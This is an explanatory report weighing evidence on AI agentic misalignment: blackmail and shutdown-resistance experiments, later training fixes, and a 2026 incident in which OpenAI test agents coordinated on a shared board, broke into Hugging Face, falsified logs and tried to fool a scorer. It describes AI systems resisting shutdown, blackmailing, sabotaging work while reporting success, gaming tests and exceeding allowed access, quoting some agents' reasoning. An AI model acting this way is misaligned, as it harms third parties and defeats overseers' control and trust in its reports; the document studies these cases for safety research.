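The comparison with actors also has a limit, because an actor playing a blackmailer doesn't post the letter. If a model has a working email tool, the harness sends the emails it requests whether or not the model is playing a part. Storytelling would weaken the case that these models have lasting goals of their own, but a real person in Johnson's position would still get the email.

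Some readers even questioned whether blackmail was wrong in a scenario built to justify it. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Tales of Agentic Misalignment* describes a dispute over this between the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist and Evan Hubinger of Anthropic. Mowshowitz agrees with Hubinger that Claude shouldn't blackmail anyone in such a situation, however unrealistic it is.

### Confusion about instructions

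A third explanation is that the models didn't know which instruction to follow. The main evidence comes from a different experiment, by Palisade Research, a nonprofit that works on the risk of losing control of AI agents. Palisade gave models a series of maths problems to solve on a computer. Partway through, the models saw a warning that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown. Some models disabled the shutdown script and carried on with the maths, sometimes after Palisade had told them to allow the shutdown.

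Researchers at Google DeepMind then ran a similar experiment, read the model's written reasoning, and found that it was trying to finish what it took to be its main job. Their paper, *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, reports that resistance disappeared in their tests once the prompt made clear that allowing the shutdown mattered more than the maths. The models complied even when the prompt said that a newer model would replace them, and they also complied when the shutdown came after they had finished the maths. The researchers concluded that the set-up gave little evidence of a drive to survive. They thought it did show a risk of accidents, because it is hard to write instructions that cover everything an agent might run into.

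Palisade Research had also tried clearer instructions, which reduced the resistance but did not eliminate it. The DeepMind researchers tested Palisade's wording and found that it worked less well than theirs. In February 2026 Palisade reported similar results from a demonstration with a robot. In simulated trials, explicit instructions to allow shutdown again reduced resistance without eliminating it.

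The two groups disagreed less than this suggests. Palisade had set out to test whether models would resist shutdown to keep pursuing their goals, which they could do without wishing to live. In December 2025 it wrote that current training seems to produce models that "go hard" at tasks. It also conceded that research on model behaviour mostly shows that a model can do something under certain conditions, and shows less about when and why it does.

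The models differed widely. The philosopher David Thorstad summarises Palisade's published figures in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026). Three of the thirteen models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. An instruction to comply cut this to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 that shutdown took priority over any other instruction reduced its rate to 2%.

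Summerfield and colleagues suggest a control for experiments like the shutdown one. Researchers would tell a model to recommend one dessert, let it learn that another is better, and see whether it wavers. If it does, wavering between "finish the maths" and "allow the shutdown" may be the same ordinary behaviour in a more frightening setting. This is a good objection to the shutdown experiment, because both courses of action came from the instructions. It is weaker against the blackmail study, because nobody had told the models to blackmail anyone, and Claude Opus 4 still did so in over a third of runs when instructed not to.

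Confusion doesn't rule out instrumental convergence either. One commenter on the DeepMind post argued that a model which avoids shutdown to finish its maths is following exactly the logic that worries risk theorists, even if a clear instruction can override it. Another replied that this logic is tied to one task and gives little evidence that training has made models preserve themselves in general. Both descriptions fit the results. But a model that avoids shutdown only to finish a task no longer has that reason once the task ends, so an argument for takeover also has to show that the model has a lasting goal.

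A newer experiment, *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026), helps to separate confusion from persistence. It took records of ordinary coding work, inserted a request to stop, and asked seven recent models to continue from there. The models could check whether the request came from the authorised operator. Over 63,000 trials they nearly always stopped. Average non-compliance was 0.8%, 3.6% and 1.4% on three sets of tasks, and the highest single result was 11.7%, for the open-weight model Qwen 3.8 27B.

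When they couldn't check the stop request, most of the models ignored it more often. On the set where Qwen did worst, the rate at which it ignored the request rose to 47.5%, and the rate for Anthropic's Fable 5 rose from zero to 23%. Some of this may be sensible caution about fake requests. When the researchers planted 32 fake stop requests in files the models had to read, Gemini 3.1 Pro obeyed 26 and Fable 5 obeyed one.

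Doubt about who was asking can't explain every failure to stop, because some models confirmed that a request was genuine and still didn't stop. They often gave unfinished work as the reason. After a warning that it had nearly used up its budget and must stop immediately, Kimi K3 wrote that it needed to "quickly apply the fix before running out of budget". That looks much more like attachment to the task than a wish to survive.

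### What training removed

The 2025 blackmail rates come from models that have since been superseded, and Anthropic has largely trained the behaviour out of its own models. Kutasov and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4.5 scored zero on the company's agentic misalignment tests. The way Anthropic trained the behaviour out is also evidence about what caused it.

The researchers first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI declining to misbehave in scenarios much like the test. The average rate of misbehaviour across three scenarios fell only from 22% to 15%. When they rewrote the examples so that the AI also reasoned about its values, the rate fell to about 3%, and a larger set of such examples brought it to about 1%.

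A quite different set of examples worked equally well with about 1/28 of the data. In these examples, a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives advice, with no tools and nobody threatening it. Training on them also improved behaviour on a broader automated audit, much more than training on near-copies of the test did. In a separate experiment, documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave) and stories about well-behaved AI cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

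The released models showed the same pattern. Anthropic had trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios resembling the test, and its blackmail rate was near zero. But in situations far from that training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5. A model may therefore score low on the blackmail test just because it was trained on similar scenarios.

Bengio and colleagues had given two reasons to expect self-preserving systems: training on rewards and imitation of humans. Kutasov and colleagues decided that Anthropic's reward training was mostly not the cause of the blackmail, partly because further training of that kind reduced it. Their explanation is much closer to imitation, and it is somewhat reassuring, since a few million words of good advice could apparently displace the imitated character. But they warn that their methods wouldn't stop a model learning to reward hack from tasks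 that encourage it, and that their tests can't rule out harmful behaviour in other situations.

Repeating the 2025 scenarios no longer reveals much. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) replicated two of them. The models clearly refused to leak documents, and instead of blackmailing anyone, they either refused or gave unfinished, hedging responses. The paper calls for harder and less public scenarios.

Some of the original researchers have since built new experiments. In one scenario from *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026), a model works on a research project at an AI company and finds records of its own earlier objections to an experiment. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment in 19 of 20 runs. In 11 of those it did so secretly, for instance by swapping a key file for one full of zeros and reporting a successful run. Of the other eleven models, only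 Kimi K2.6 interfered secretly, in one run. Lynch and colleagues caution against ranking models on these figures, because they had searched for failures and tuned the scenario to particular models. Gemini also wrote in 12 of its runs that it might be in a test.

### What people took "agentic" to mean

In the title of Anthropic's 2025 study, "agentic" mainly means that the models could act through tools. Anthropic contrasts chatbots that answer questions with systems that use email and other software on someone's behalf. But it defines "agentic misalignment" as models "independently and intentionally" choosing harmful actions, and a reader can easily take that to mean the models have a lasting intention to do harm.

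The study was partly meant to make an impression. Willison (2026) quotes a member of Anthropic's alignment-science team, who told the journalist Gideon Lewis-Kraus that the point of the blackmail exercise was "to have something to describe to policymakers". The study led to dramatic headlines, such as Fox 5 NY's *AI willing to let humans die, blackmail to avoid shutdown, report finds*. Fortune (2025) reported that all the leading models had behaved similarly and that the lowest blackmail rate was 79%, but that figure covered only the five models in Anthropic's summary chart. The lowest rate in the full chart was zero, which makes it much harder to argue that any capable AI will tend to blackmail.

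Representative Scott Perry cited Palisade at a House hearing and said that "the AI has chosen on occasion to further its goals" over those of the people who wrote the code. In the shutdown experiment, the goal was to complete a set of maths problems the user had assigned. Betsy Atkins, who chairs Google Cloud's advisory board, said of the Anthropic study that every model had "burrowed into systems they were not authorized to get access to", but Anthropic had given the models access to the email.

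Thorstad accepts that some current systems resist shutdown in some situations, and that future ones probably will too without substantial intervention. But he argues that such claims leave out a step, because it doesn't follow that systems will resist when their actions would lead to a catastrophe. He points out that Palisade studied a single task in which nothing serious was at stake. That objection doesn't apply to the Anthropic study, where models let a fictional man die, but resistance to shutdown in a catastrophe still doesn't follow. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a legal paper that uses both experiments to argue about regulation, says the experiments show that the behaviours are possible but "do not show that they are common".

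Dismissals of the study made the opposite error. In Fox Business' *Expert rips ‘irresponsible’ AI study over blackmail scenarios*, David Sacks, co-chair of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, said the researchers had revised the prompt over 200 times until blackmail was "really the only logical result". He concluded that "the AI is not scheming" and was in effect following instructions.

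Sacks was right that the researchers had worked hard to get the result. Lynch, the study's first author, said in a post quoted in *Was Anthropics case study where agents used blackmail to avoid shutdown debunked?* that they had tried hundreds of prompts on Claude. But he was surprised that the same prompts then worked on other companies' models. The scenario also didn't make blackmail inevitable, since GPT-4o blackmailed in only 15% of runs with the same prompt. And "following instructions" is an odd description of the runs in which Claude Opus 4 broke a rule against using personal affairs as leverage.

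Sacks also said that nobody had seen such behaviour outside the laboratory. That is a better argument because it concerns what agents actually do, but it holds only until such behaviour appears in the real world. Lynch and colleagues already cite one real-world warning sign, an agent that published a personal attack on a volunteer software maintainer who had rejected its code.

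## What did OpenAI's agents do in the July 2026 Hugging Face incident?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the computer systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking skill, and Hugging Face had no part in it. The blackmail and shutdown experiments, by contrast, had no real victims, and critics could say that the researchers had set them up to get a dramatic result.

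The main sources are OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), which summarises the company's technical report, and *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), published the same day. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices and studied about 1,300 transcripts of what each agent wrote and did.

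### A test with impossible tasks

The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks in computer security. In each one, an agent must use a specified weakness in a program to retrieve a hidden piece of data, the "flag". To find out the most its models could do, OpenAI switched off some of the safeguards it uses for customers. From July 7 it launched tens of thousands of agents, some with enough budget to run for days. It intended each agent to work alone and without internet access.

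OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the ExploitGym tasks. Many of the benchmark's tasks probably have no solution, because the specified weakness doesn't let anyone reach the flag. The benchmark's creators didn't intend this, and they estimate that it affects 30% to 40% of the target programs.

On July 8, an agent with an impossible task noticed that it could leave notes for other agents in a shared service for installing software. It posted a request for help, and within a few hours more than 50 agents were using the service as a message board. The 198 unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks agents discussed there.

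By July 13, about 1,200 agents had used the board and sent over 70,000 messages and files. Between July 11 and July 13, agents broke into Hugging Face's production systems and copied some private data and source code. Wijk and colleagues estimate that about 700 agents took part in the attack. Roughly 95% of them were instances of one internal research model. OpenAI had trained this model to be persistent and to work with other agents, and did not intend to release it. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI offers to the public.

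Most of the agents in the test never found the board, so the 1,200 aren't a typical sample. But of the 533 agents already active there when the attack took off, over 90% joined in.

### What the agents wanted from Hugging Face

Within hours of setting up the board, and days before the attack, the agents had found a way to calculate the flag for any task. This casts doubt on early accounts that gave stealing answers as the motive, including Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack*, which was published before the August reports.

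They didn't simply submit those flags, because some of them had read the public paper on ExploitGym and concluded that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and fail any agent that had found the flag in the wrong way. After that, they spent most of their effort looking for ways to fool this scorer. METR and Redwood said in a statement that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked (quoted in Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).

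OpenAI's version of the test didn't check transcripts. The agents could have passed by submitting the calculated flags, so the effort didn't raise their score.

Wijk and colleagues used a language model to label the reasons that 100 agents gave in their chains of thought when they joined at the peak of the attack. An agent could have several reasons:

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
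| Learning about the scorer or getting access to it | 97 |
| Finding a solution or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Getting shared infrastructure or login credentials | 66 |
| Exploring in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Getting the task's target program reset | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The investigators had no time to check these labels carefully. OpenAI puts more weight than the investigators do on the search for solutions as a motive. That motive is hard to separate from the search for clues about the scorer, because records of earlier attempts might contain both.

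Many agents also tried to falsify the records of their own actions, and at least 96 succeeded in small tests. OpenAI's technical report says that none of the attempts OpenAI observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. But Wijk and colleagues found false entries in the transcripts OpenAI gave them. The two statements may refer to different logs, but there is still some doubt about how far investigators can trust such records.

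The agents' instructions allowed them to exploit only the specified weakness, and agents often wrote in the transcripts that attacking Hugging Face was outside the task. One of them noted this and went on, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." This contradicts Fortune's (2026) claim in July that the AI "didn't know it was hacking". Confusion about instructions explains very little here, though it explained much of the behavior in the shutdown experiments.

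Experts disagreed about whether the agents had gone "rogue". Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor, told Scientific American that they hadn't, because the system did what it was asked to do. Marius Hobbhahn, head of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, thought the word fitted if it meant behaviour far outside what OpenAI intended, but not if it meant that the system had malicious goals of its own. "Rogue" is ambiguous in much the same way as "agent", and only Hobbhahn's first meaning has good support in the record.

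### Plans that lasted for days

Something that pursues a goal plans over long periods and adapts when blocked. The agents on the board did both. The agent that had started the board was running short of budget when another arrived with the same task and much more budget left. The first agent wrote up its findings and handed the work to the second, which Wijk and colleagues call PHASEONE[big] because OpenAI withheld part of its name. PHASEONE[big] then sent out hundreds of assignments. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had at some point received work that traced back to that agent.

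In the Dwarkesh Podcast interview *Ajeya Cotra*, Cotra compared this with earlier cheating. A year before, she said, a coding agent that cheated would typically find the tests for its program and edit them, which took minutes. The most ambitious cases METR had described since then lasted hours. The projects on the message board ran for about five days, and she thought the agents were willing to start projects that might take weeks.

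At first the investigators couldn't tell whether the agents' messages about assignments and approvals had any effect. Cotra said it might have been "some sort of weird play-acting". On their third visit they had nearly complete transcripts and could match messages to the agents that wrote and read them. They found agents carrying out assignments and building on each other's results, so the messages did affect the agents' work. This doesn't refute the storytelling explanation of the blackmail results, because a model can play a part and do real work at the same time.

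A coding agent normally starts each job from a fresh prompt, but here notes, tools and unfinished projects stayed on the board after the agents that made them had stopped. On July 19, agents running on a different OpenAI model found material that the earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain access to OpenAI's own systems. This didn't depend on any single model's memory. The later agents were working on the same test, so the episode doesn't show that an aim carried over to unrelated work.

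### Collecting access that might be useful

The agents often had no definite idea how breaking into Hugging Face would help them. Many joined because they might find something they could share. One agent that became a coordinator of the attack reasoned that it had a large budget and "can help broader ecosystem". Agents also spent time on better internet access and on shared tools for every project on the board.

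Cotra sees signs of instrumental convergence in this, and she has a good case. The hide-and-seek players that Carlsmith cited also learned to seize useful objects, but it was unclear how much they planned. The agents on the board wrote down why they sought general capabilities before acquiring them, though as far as anyone can tell, their purpose was still to pass the test.

### Helping others at a cost

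Instrumental convergence also predicts that agents will try to stay in operation, but the record fits this prediction less well. Some agents volunteered for experiments that could ruin their own task or end their run early. One kind of experiment was meant to reveal how the scorer worked, but only after the volunteer had submitted its answer and stopped, so the volunteer itself could learn nothing from it.

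An agent with a very large budget left hesitated over such an experiment but agreed after others pressed it, reasoning, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." Like many volunteers, it had already seen a flag that the agents had calculated, and it expected the scorer to fail it for that, so it was giving up less than it seems. The agent that first suggested these experiments withdrew from its own turn after estimating the risk to its task at more than 10%.

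That is hard to reconcile with the strong survival instinct that the World Economic Forum, paraphrasing Bengio, attributed to AI systems. It fits better with agents that valued their own run as a means to passing the test, and valued it less when they expected to fail and other agents could still benefit. Training may also explain some of the generosity. OpenAI had trained its models to collaborate in some settings, and a researcher there suggested to Wijk and colleagues that this could be why agents accepted each other's assignments.

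### Shared mistakes and quarrels

The agents' biggest mistake was to believe that the scorer included a check that OpenAI had never installed, and hundreds of them spent days trying to deceive it. Some also thought that Hugging Face might host part of the test, and PHASEONE[big] seems to have lost interest in the attack when the agents it sent to look found no connection between the two. Others claimed, from very little data, to have found a pattern in when their machines would restart, and they were wrong. Nearly all the agents were copies of one model that had read the same sources, so agreement among a thousand of them was not much stronger evidence than the confidence of one.

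They also interfered with each other. They had rules for who could use a shared resource and when, but broke them often enough to prompt angry messages. One agent proposed a risky step and gave the others about 40 seconds to object. Another accidentally posted under someone else's name, and some agents then began signing their messages cryptographically.

A few agents refused to take part. One saw what the others were doing to Hugging Face and wrote, "clearly unethical. We won't." Another vetoed a proposal to email the owner of a private dataset, on the grounds that it would manipulate a real person, although the agents involved were already using a system they had hacked. But ethical objections rarely changed much. One agent wrote that it shouldn't do unauthorised harm to real systems, then dropped the objection when another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline.

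These exchanges make it hard to treat the agents as one mind with one plan. Their aims also shifted as they talked to each other. One agent noted that it had started with an exploit task and that "we've diverged into swarm/auxiliary" work.

### Little attention to people

These agents mostly didn't think about the people who could stop them, whereas the takeover argument predicts that a strategically aware system will. A search of all the transcripts found only three to six cases in which an agent considered telling a human about the hacking, and none did so. Some wrote that reporting it wasn't their task, and others that there was no user to tell, though by then agents on the board had access to the whole internet.

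The agents made almost as little effort to deceive people. In the clearest case, an agent gave a harmless-sounding description to a malicious change it had submitted at Hugging Face. Agents did often reason about how to get past automated security checks, but usually only when a check blocked their next step. On July 19, agents gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. According to Cotra, they were so conspicuous that security staff soon noticed and shut them down.

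Cotra doesn't find this very reassuring. The same kinds of model can discuss human relationships in detail, so they can presumably predict what a security team would do. She thinks if the ExploitGym paper had described human reviewers instead of an automated scorer, the agents would probably have put the same effort into fooling them. That is plausible, given how closely the agents followed the paper, but nobody has tested it.

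### What training had encouraged

OpenAI identified four patterns behind the incident: reward hacking, persistence on tasks that seemed impossible, unauthorised communication, and agents adopting goals from one another. It then searched its training records for the same behaviour.

Complex cheating and attempts to probe systems outside the task had become more common during a training run that contributed to the research model. In one case OpenAI asked an agent to recreate a software library without seeing the original. The agent found a way to reach the original, copied it exactly and received a reward, which made similar behaviour more likely. The overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly level, but the more serious kind, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply. OpenAI thinks this grew out of legitimate training in teamwork.

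Agents in training had been leaving each other notes in the same software service since May, before the message board existed, and one team at OpenAI saw some of this at the time. Heavy use by agents crashed the service on July 4. OpenAI rebuilt it, which erased the notes. The people leading the response didn't realise how much the agents had been communicating. Three days later, the company restarted the tests.

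Training can't have taught the agents the whole plan because, as Cotra points out, it never gave them the chance to spend days on joint research or to attack Hugging Face on this scale. But parts of the plan had precedents. OpenAI's technical report describes an agent in May that used a Hugging Face login it had found online to look for a missing file. The agents seem to have combined such habits in new ways to suit a new situation. Cotra compares this to people, who have instincts from evolution and a general ability to plan, which they can use to pursue goals such as becoming a senator.

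This bears on reward and imitation, the two reasons Bengio and colleagues gave for expecting dangerous goals. Anthropic had decided that its reward training was mostly not the cause of the blackmail, but OpenAI's evidence shows that rewards did strengthen several of the habits that led to the Hugging Face incident. The model may still not have wanted reward itself, since a habit of trying to pass whatever test it is given would explain the behaviour about as well. The podcast's host, Dwarkesh Patel, asked why the agents tried so hard in an evaluation, where a high score wouldn't change the model. Cotra answered that a model which only made an effort during training would be useless, so a company would discard it.

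The program around the model also mattered a great deal. OpenAI later measured how often models compromise outside systems while working on ExploitGym, and found that the rate could fall more than a hundredfold with the harness and standing instructions it uses in its products. OpenAI calls these experiments preliminary. It also says that its current monitoring of chains of thought, which it hadn't applied to this test, would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach. Instead, OpenAI learned on July 20, four days after Hugging Face announced the attack, that its agents were responsible.

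### Limits of the investigation

Cotra suspects that the impossible tasks contributed more to the incident than the subject of hacking did, partly because OpenAI has described an agent that broke out of its restrictions when given an impossible biology task. Testing this would require running the same research model on different tasks, but OpenAI has deactivated and encrypted it, and says that its own researchers can't use it either.

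GPT-5.6 Sol also did much of the analysis, reading the transcripts and producing well over a thousand pages. It made mistakes that the investigators didn't catch for some time. It tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about, so the findings may make the agents look better behaved, or better organised, than they were. GPT-5.6 Sol had itself taken part in the attack. Wijk and colleagues didn't notice it lying, but they aren't confident they would have.

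Most of the evidence about motives comes from chains of thought, which may not reflect what caused the behaviour. They deserve somewhat more trust here than in the blackmail study, because they often match long series of actions. For example, an agent would write that it was about to fake a result, and a fake result would then appear in its transcript. But OpenAI let the investigators publish only 30 extracts word for word, so they paraphrased the others and marked places where they weren't sure what the agent had meant.

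OpenAI also set the scope of the investigation. The investigators did not examine whether the agents would have been willing to do something much worse, or how training had produced their behaviour. They also did not cover the days after July 13, when agents got deeper into OpenAI's own systems. METR and Redwood took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. Forlini notes that OpenAI hasn't published the exact prompt it gave the agents.

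### What OpenAI did next

OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot". It paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it meant to release, and its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold in late August. It now monitors chains of thought whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools in reinforcement learning or evaluations. It is also changing its training to reward models for reporting a broken task or stopping safely, and to teach them to distrust unauthorised instructions. Agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol also joined the attack, so the behaviour wasn't limited to one research prototype. Wijk and colleagues mention reports of improvised message boards in incidents with other companies' agents, so it may not be limited to OpenAI either.

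## Do deployed agents show that the classical takeover scenarios are arriving?

The Hugging Face attack persuaded some people that the AI takeover theorists had warned about was starting to happen. Others had thought so since the spring, after a few smaller incidents. Written out in steps, their argument goes like this:

1. Theorists showed that capable AI agents with the wrong goals would seek power and resist correction.
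2. Companies now run capable AI agents.
3. Some of these agents misbehave, so they have the wrong goals.
4. Therefore, the takeover that the theorists described is arriving.

The first step of the argument uses "agent" to mean a goal-pursuer, as the theorists did, but the later steps use it to mean a loop agent, which is what companies run. Keeping to one meaning, as Stoneham's check requires, doesn't fix the argument. If "agent" means a loop agent throughout, the opening premise has no support, because Omohundro and Bostrom never argued that every language model with tools would seek power. If it means a goal-pursuer throughout, the argument needs evidence that the products on sale are goal-pursuers, and selling them as "agents" isn't evidence of that.

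The term "wrong goals" is also ambiguous. In the takeover argument, a wrong goal is one that a system plans towards. An agent that deletes the wrong file has misbehaved, but it may only have misread its instructions or repeated a behavior learned in training.

The argument would work much better with three bridging premises:

- Today's agents, or others that companies will soon build in much the same way, have goals that outlast the task in front of them.
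- They seek power, such as money, computing resources or access to other systems, because it serves those goals.
- They resist people who try to correct them or switch them off, because that would get in the way of those goals.

An agent's reasons for acting matter as much as what it does. An agent that takes extra computing power to finish its current task has no further use for that power once the task is done.

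### Three incidents in three weeks

Krueger's *Rogue AI is already here* (2026), a March commentary in Fortune, comes close to making the argument in this form. David Krueger researches AI at the Université de Montréal and founded a nonprofit that campaigns against the race to build superintelligence. He described three events from the previous three weeks. An AI agent published an attack on a software engineer who had rejected its code. An agent belonging to Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, deleted her emails in bulk and ignored her commands to stop. A Chinese agent diverted computing power to mine cryptocurrency. Krueger called this "a pattern", wrote that "Rogue AI is no longer hypothetical", and said that the debate over AI turning against humans "can now be laid to rest".

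Yue stopped the email agent with what Krueger calls the digital equivalent of pulling the plug. Krueger doesn't report that the agent did anything to prevent this, though its earlier failure to stop sounds like resistance to correction. The coding agents in the *ShutdownMod* experiment also sometimes ignored requests to stop, often giving unfinished work as the reason.

Mining cryptocurrency is the best candidate for power-seeking, since money helps with nearly any goal. But Krueger himself says "we have no idea why" the agent did it. The bridging premise is about why agents acquire resources, so an unexplained case gives it little support.

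The agent that attacked the engineer behaved most like something pursuing a goal, because it tried something else when it met an obstacle. It may have been trying to get its code accepted, but it may also have been continuing a kind of quarrel common on the internet, much as the models in the blackmail study may have been continuing a thriller.

Nothing suggests that a single aim connected these events. In all of them, agents did harmful things that nobody asked for. Three cases are also less alarming if many agents were running at the time, and Krueger doesn't estimate how many were. A product that spreads quickly can cause more incidents each month even while it gets safer.

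Krueger's narrower claims are more convincing. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot told an Australian professor that it could blackmail and hack him, and most people didn't worry, because it couldn't. An agent with an email account and a command line might be able to. Krueger is also right that current tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe. Both are good reasons to be careful about what agents can access, whether or not they have goals of their own.

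### Civilizations and warning shots

The Hugging Face attack gave alarmed observers much better evidence. In late August, Dwarkesh Patel published an essay on the Dwarkesh Podcast website about "three consecutive secret AI civilizations" at OpenAI. The first consisted of agents that left each other notes during training. The second attacked Hugging Face, and the third used what the second had left behind to take over part of OpenAI's systems. Patel likened two of the leading agents to Philip of Macedon and Alexander the Great.

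"Civilization" can mislead in much the same way as "agent". Civilisations outlive their members and have purposes that nobody outside assigned to them. Patel has some evidence of continuity, since later agents built on what earlier ones had left. But OpenAI launched these agents and gave them their tasks, and as far as anyone can tell, the ones that attacked Hugging Face were still trying to pass their test. Patel says he would use the word for an alien species that behaved this way, but he might hesitate if someone else had given the aliens their task.

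Patel also says it is "totally consistent with public evidence" that the agents set up hidden copies of themselves inside OpenAI or stole their own weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, though he doubts that they did. An OpenAI researcher who posts as Roon replied that the machines the agents had taken over didn't have access to the weights. There is so little public evidence that many things that never happened are also consistent with it. Patel's complaint that no independent investigator has examined the takeover of OpenAI's systems is stronger.

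In the essay's addendum, Patel says the crux is whether smarter models with similar incentives to cheat could manipulate the training of their successors, and whether this could continue once AI systems are improving themselves. You can try to answer these questions without deciding what to call the models.

The investigator Ajeya Cotra called the incident a "warning shot" in the Dwarkesh Podcast interview *Inside the OpenAI agent swarm that hacked Hugging Face*. This is also a narrower claim, because a warning shot isn't the attack itself. It implies only that something worse could follow, which is reasonable as long as the causes of the incident remain. OpenAI describes the models' actions as "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks", which doesn't commit the company to saying that the models had lasting goals.

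*On the Loose* (2026), a commentary from the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, calls the Hugging Face incident an early example of AI that has "gone rogue", since the agents acted without any human's knowledge or approval. But it adds that the agents' weights stayed on OpenAI's computers, so somebody could have found the machines and unplugged them. The writer Samuel Hammond reserves "rogue AI" for a system that has escaped its servers and is acting to evade human control. The Hugging Face agents don't meet that standard, which is the one that matters for takeover.

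Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought* reports Cotra's impression, from an essay, that the incident went over 50% of the distance towards a complete AI takeover. She was comparing it with the cheating that was known six months earlier, not estimating a probability. Her comparison covered the scale of the behaviour, the cooperation between agents, the ambition and duration of their misaligned goals, and their deceptiveness. She thought another jump of this size could lead agents to try hard to keep a "rogue deployment" running, meaning agents that operate inside the company without its knowledge. She expected leading agents to be capable of this within six months, or by about the end of February 2027.

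The forecast about capability has a date, so people can at least partly check it. The 50% is much harder to check because nobody has measured the whole distance. Even if AI systems have covered half of it, they may not cover the rest.

### The argument from training

A better case for alarm doesn't need the word "agent". Scott Alexander makes it in *The Hugging Face Incident*, published on Astral Codex Ten in July. He starts from the "paperclip maximizer", an old thought experiment in which an AI told to make as many paperclips as possible converts the entire world into paperclips. Sceptics said language models had made this worry obsolete, because these models only predict text and will imitate a nice person if asked.

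Alexander thinks language models offered only a temporary reprieve. Companies want systems that can finish complex jobs, so they add what he calls agency training, in which models practise coding, hacking and games. He argues that this gives models goals based on success at tasks. A model would "want" to succeed at its current task, repeat the kinds of action that had helped it succeed before, and gain capabilities that would make it more successful in general.

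Cotra gives a similar account in her Dwarkesh Podcast interview. Models first learn concepts such as sacrifice from human text. Reinforcement learning then rewards them for succeeding at difficult tasks, and she thinks its whole point is to create "software that can creatively pursue goals". Companies are paying for this. A model that keeps trying new approaches to a hard maths problem is useful, but it may also keep trying when the only approaches left are forbidden.

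If training is the cause, other companies' models should show similar behaviour, and to some extent they do. Platformer reports that every model in a recent UK AI Security Institute study of cyber evaluations tried to cheat at least some of the time. Ethan Perez, who leads Anthropic's alignment team, said that no lab had a robust solution.

Alexander wrote before the August reports and assumed that the agents had attacked Hugging Face to steal the answer key. They turned out to be mainly looking for ways to fool the scorer. This correction doesn't undermine his argument, since fooling a scorer is also a way to pass a test. But because the argument fits either motive, the details of the attack support it less than they might seem to.

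The argument from training supports the premise about power more than it supports the other bridging premises. If broad capabilities help with many different tasks, training on many tasks should favour acquiring them. The Hugging Face agents did collect internet access and login details before they had a definite use for them. Cotra thinks they would probably have launched extra agents of their own if they had found an easy way to. During the days she studied, they seem to have lacked the permissions to do so, and they kept planning around the task and budget they had been given.

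The case for lasting goals is weaker. A model could try to succeed at every job without having any aim that extends from one job to the next, just as a barrister who wants to win every case may argue opposite sides of the same question in successive weeks. A takeover would need a single system that combines planning with persistence across tasks. In one of Alexander's own examples, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 used to silently open a calculator and add 1 + 1 on about 5% of unrelated queries, apparently because training had reinforced using the calculator. The habit persisted across tasks, but there was no plan behind it. The Hugging Face agents had elaborate plans, but so far as anyone knows, those plans served a single test.

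Cotra describes one way deployed agents could lead to a classical takeover scenario. Agents given impossible tasks might secretly launch a colony of other agents to help them cheat. No human would have set the colony's budget or known that it existed. The colony could recruit each new model the company trained, and over time its purpose might change from helping agents cheat to keeping itself going, even if no model had a lasting goal at the start.

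The story is coherent but relies on several guesses. The change of purpose is the one with the least evidence. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, worries that groups of agents can "alter their own goals through collective bootstrapping". Perhaps they can, but goals that change so easily might drift away from self-preservation as well as towards it.

Alexander leaves the premise about resistance as a question, asking whether an AI would resist being switched off if that would stop it getting a good score. A goal of succeeding at the task gives the AI a reason to resist, at least until the task is over. The shutdown experiments found some resistance of this kind, and clear instructions removed most of it.

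The evidence that agents hide their actions from people is also mixed. Alexander describes a test in which Claude Mythos came across an answer key. Anthropic was using a tool to translate the model's internal activity into words, and the translation showed it working out how to cover its tracks. In another case, Mythos hacked its way onto the internet and then posted details of its exploit on several public websites, which would be odd if it were trying to hide. In the Hugging Face transcripts, Wijk and colleagues found that whenever agents gave a reason for tampering with their records, it was to trick the automated scorer, not humans.

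### Water on a slope

Patel's essay drew objections within a day. Anil Seth, who studies consciousness at the University of Sussex, called it "dangerously misleading", according to Hurley's *How AI's humans talk about human-like AI* (2026). Axios' *Making sense of anthropomorphic AI* quotes him as saying that agents follow their code "just as water finds its way down a slope".

According to Gizmodo's *Podcaster’s Viral Post About the Hugging Face Hack Sparks Debate Over AI*, Seth also worried that the language could distract people from how poorly OpenAI had isolated its tests, and could lead some to conclude that the agents were conscious and deserved legal rights. These are sensible reasons to choose words carefully, but they aren't evidence of what such agents will do next.

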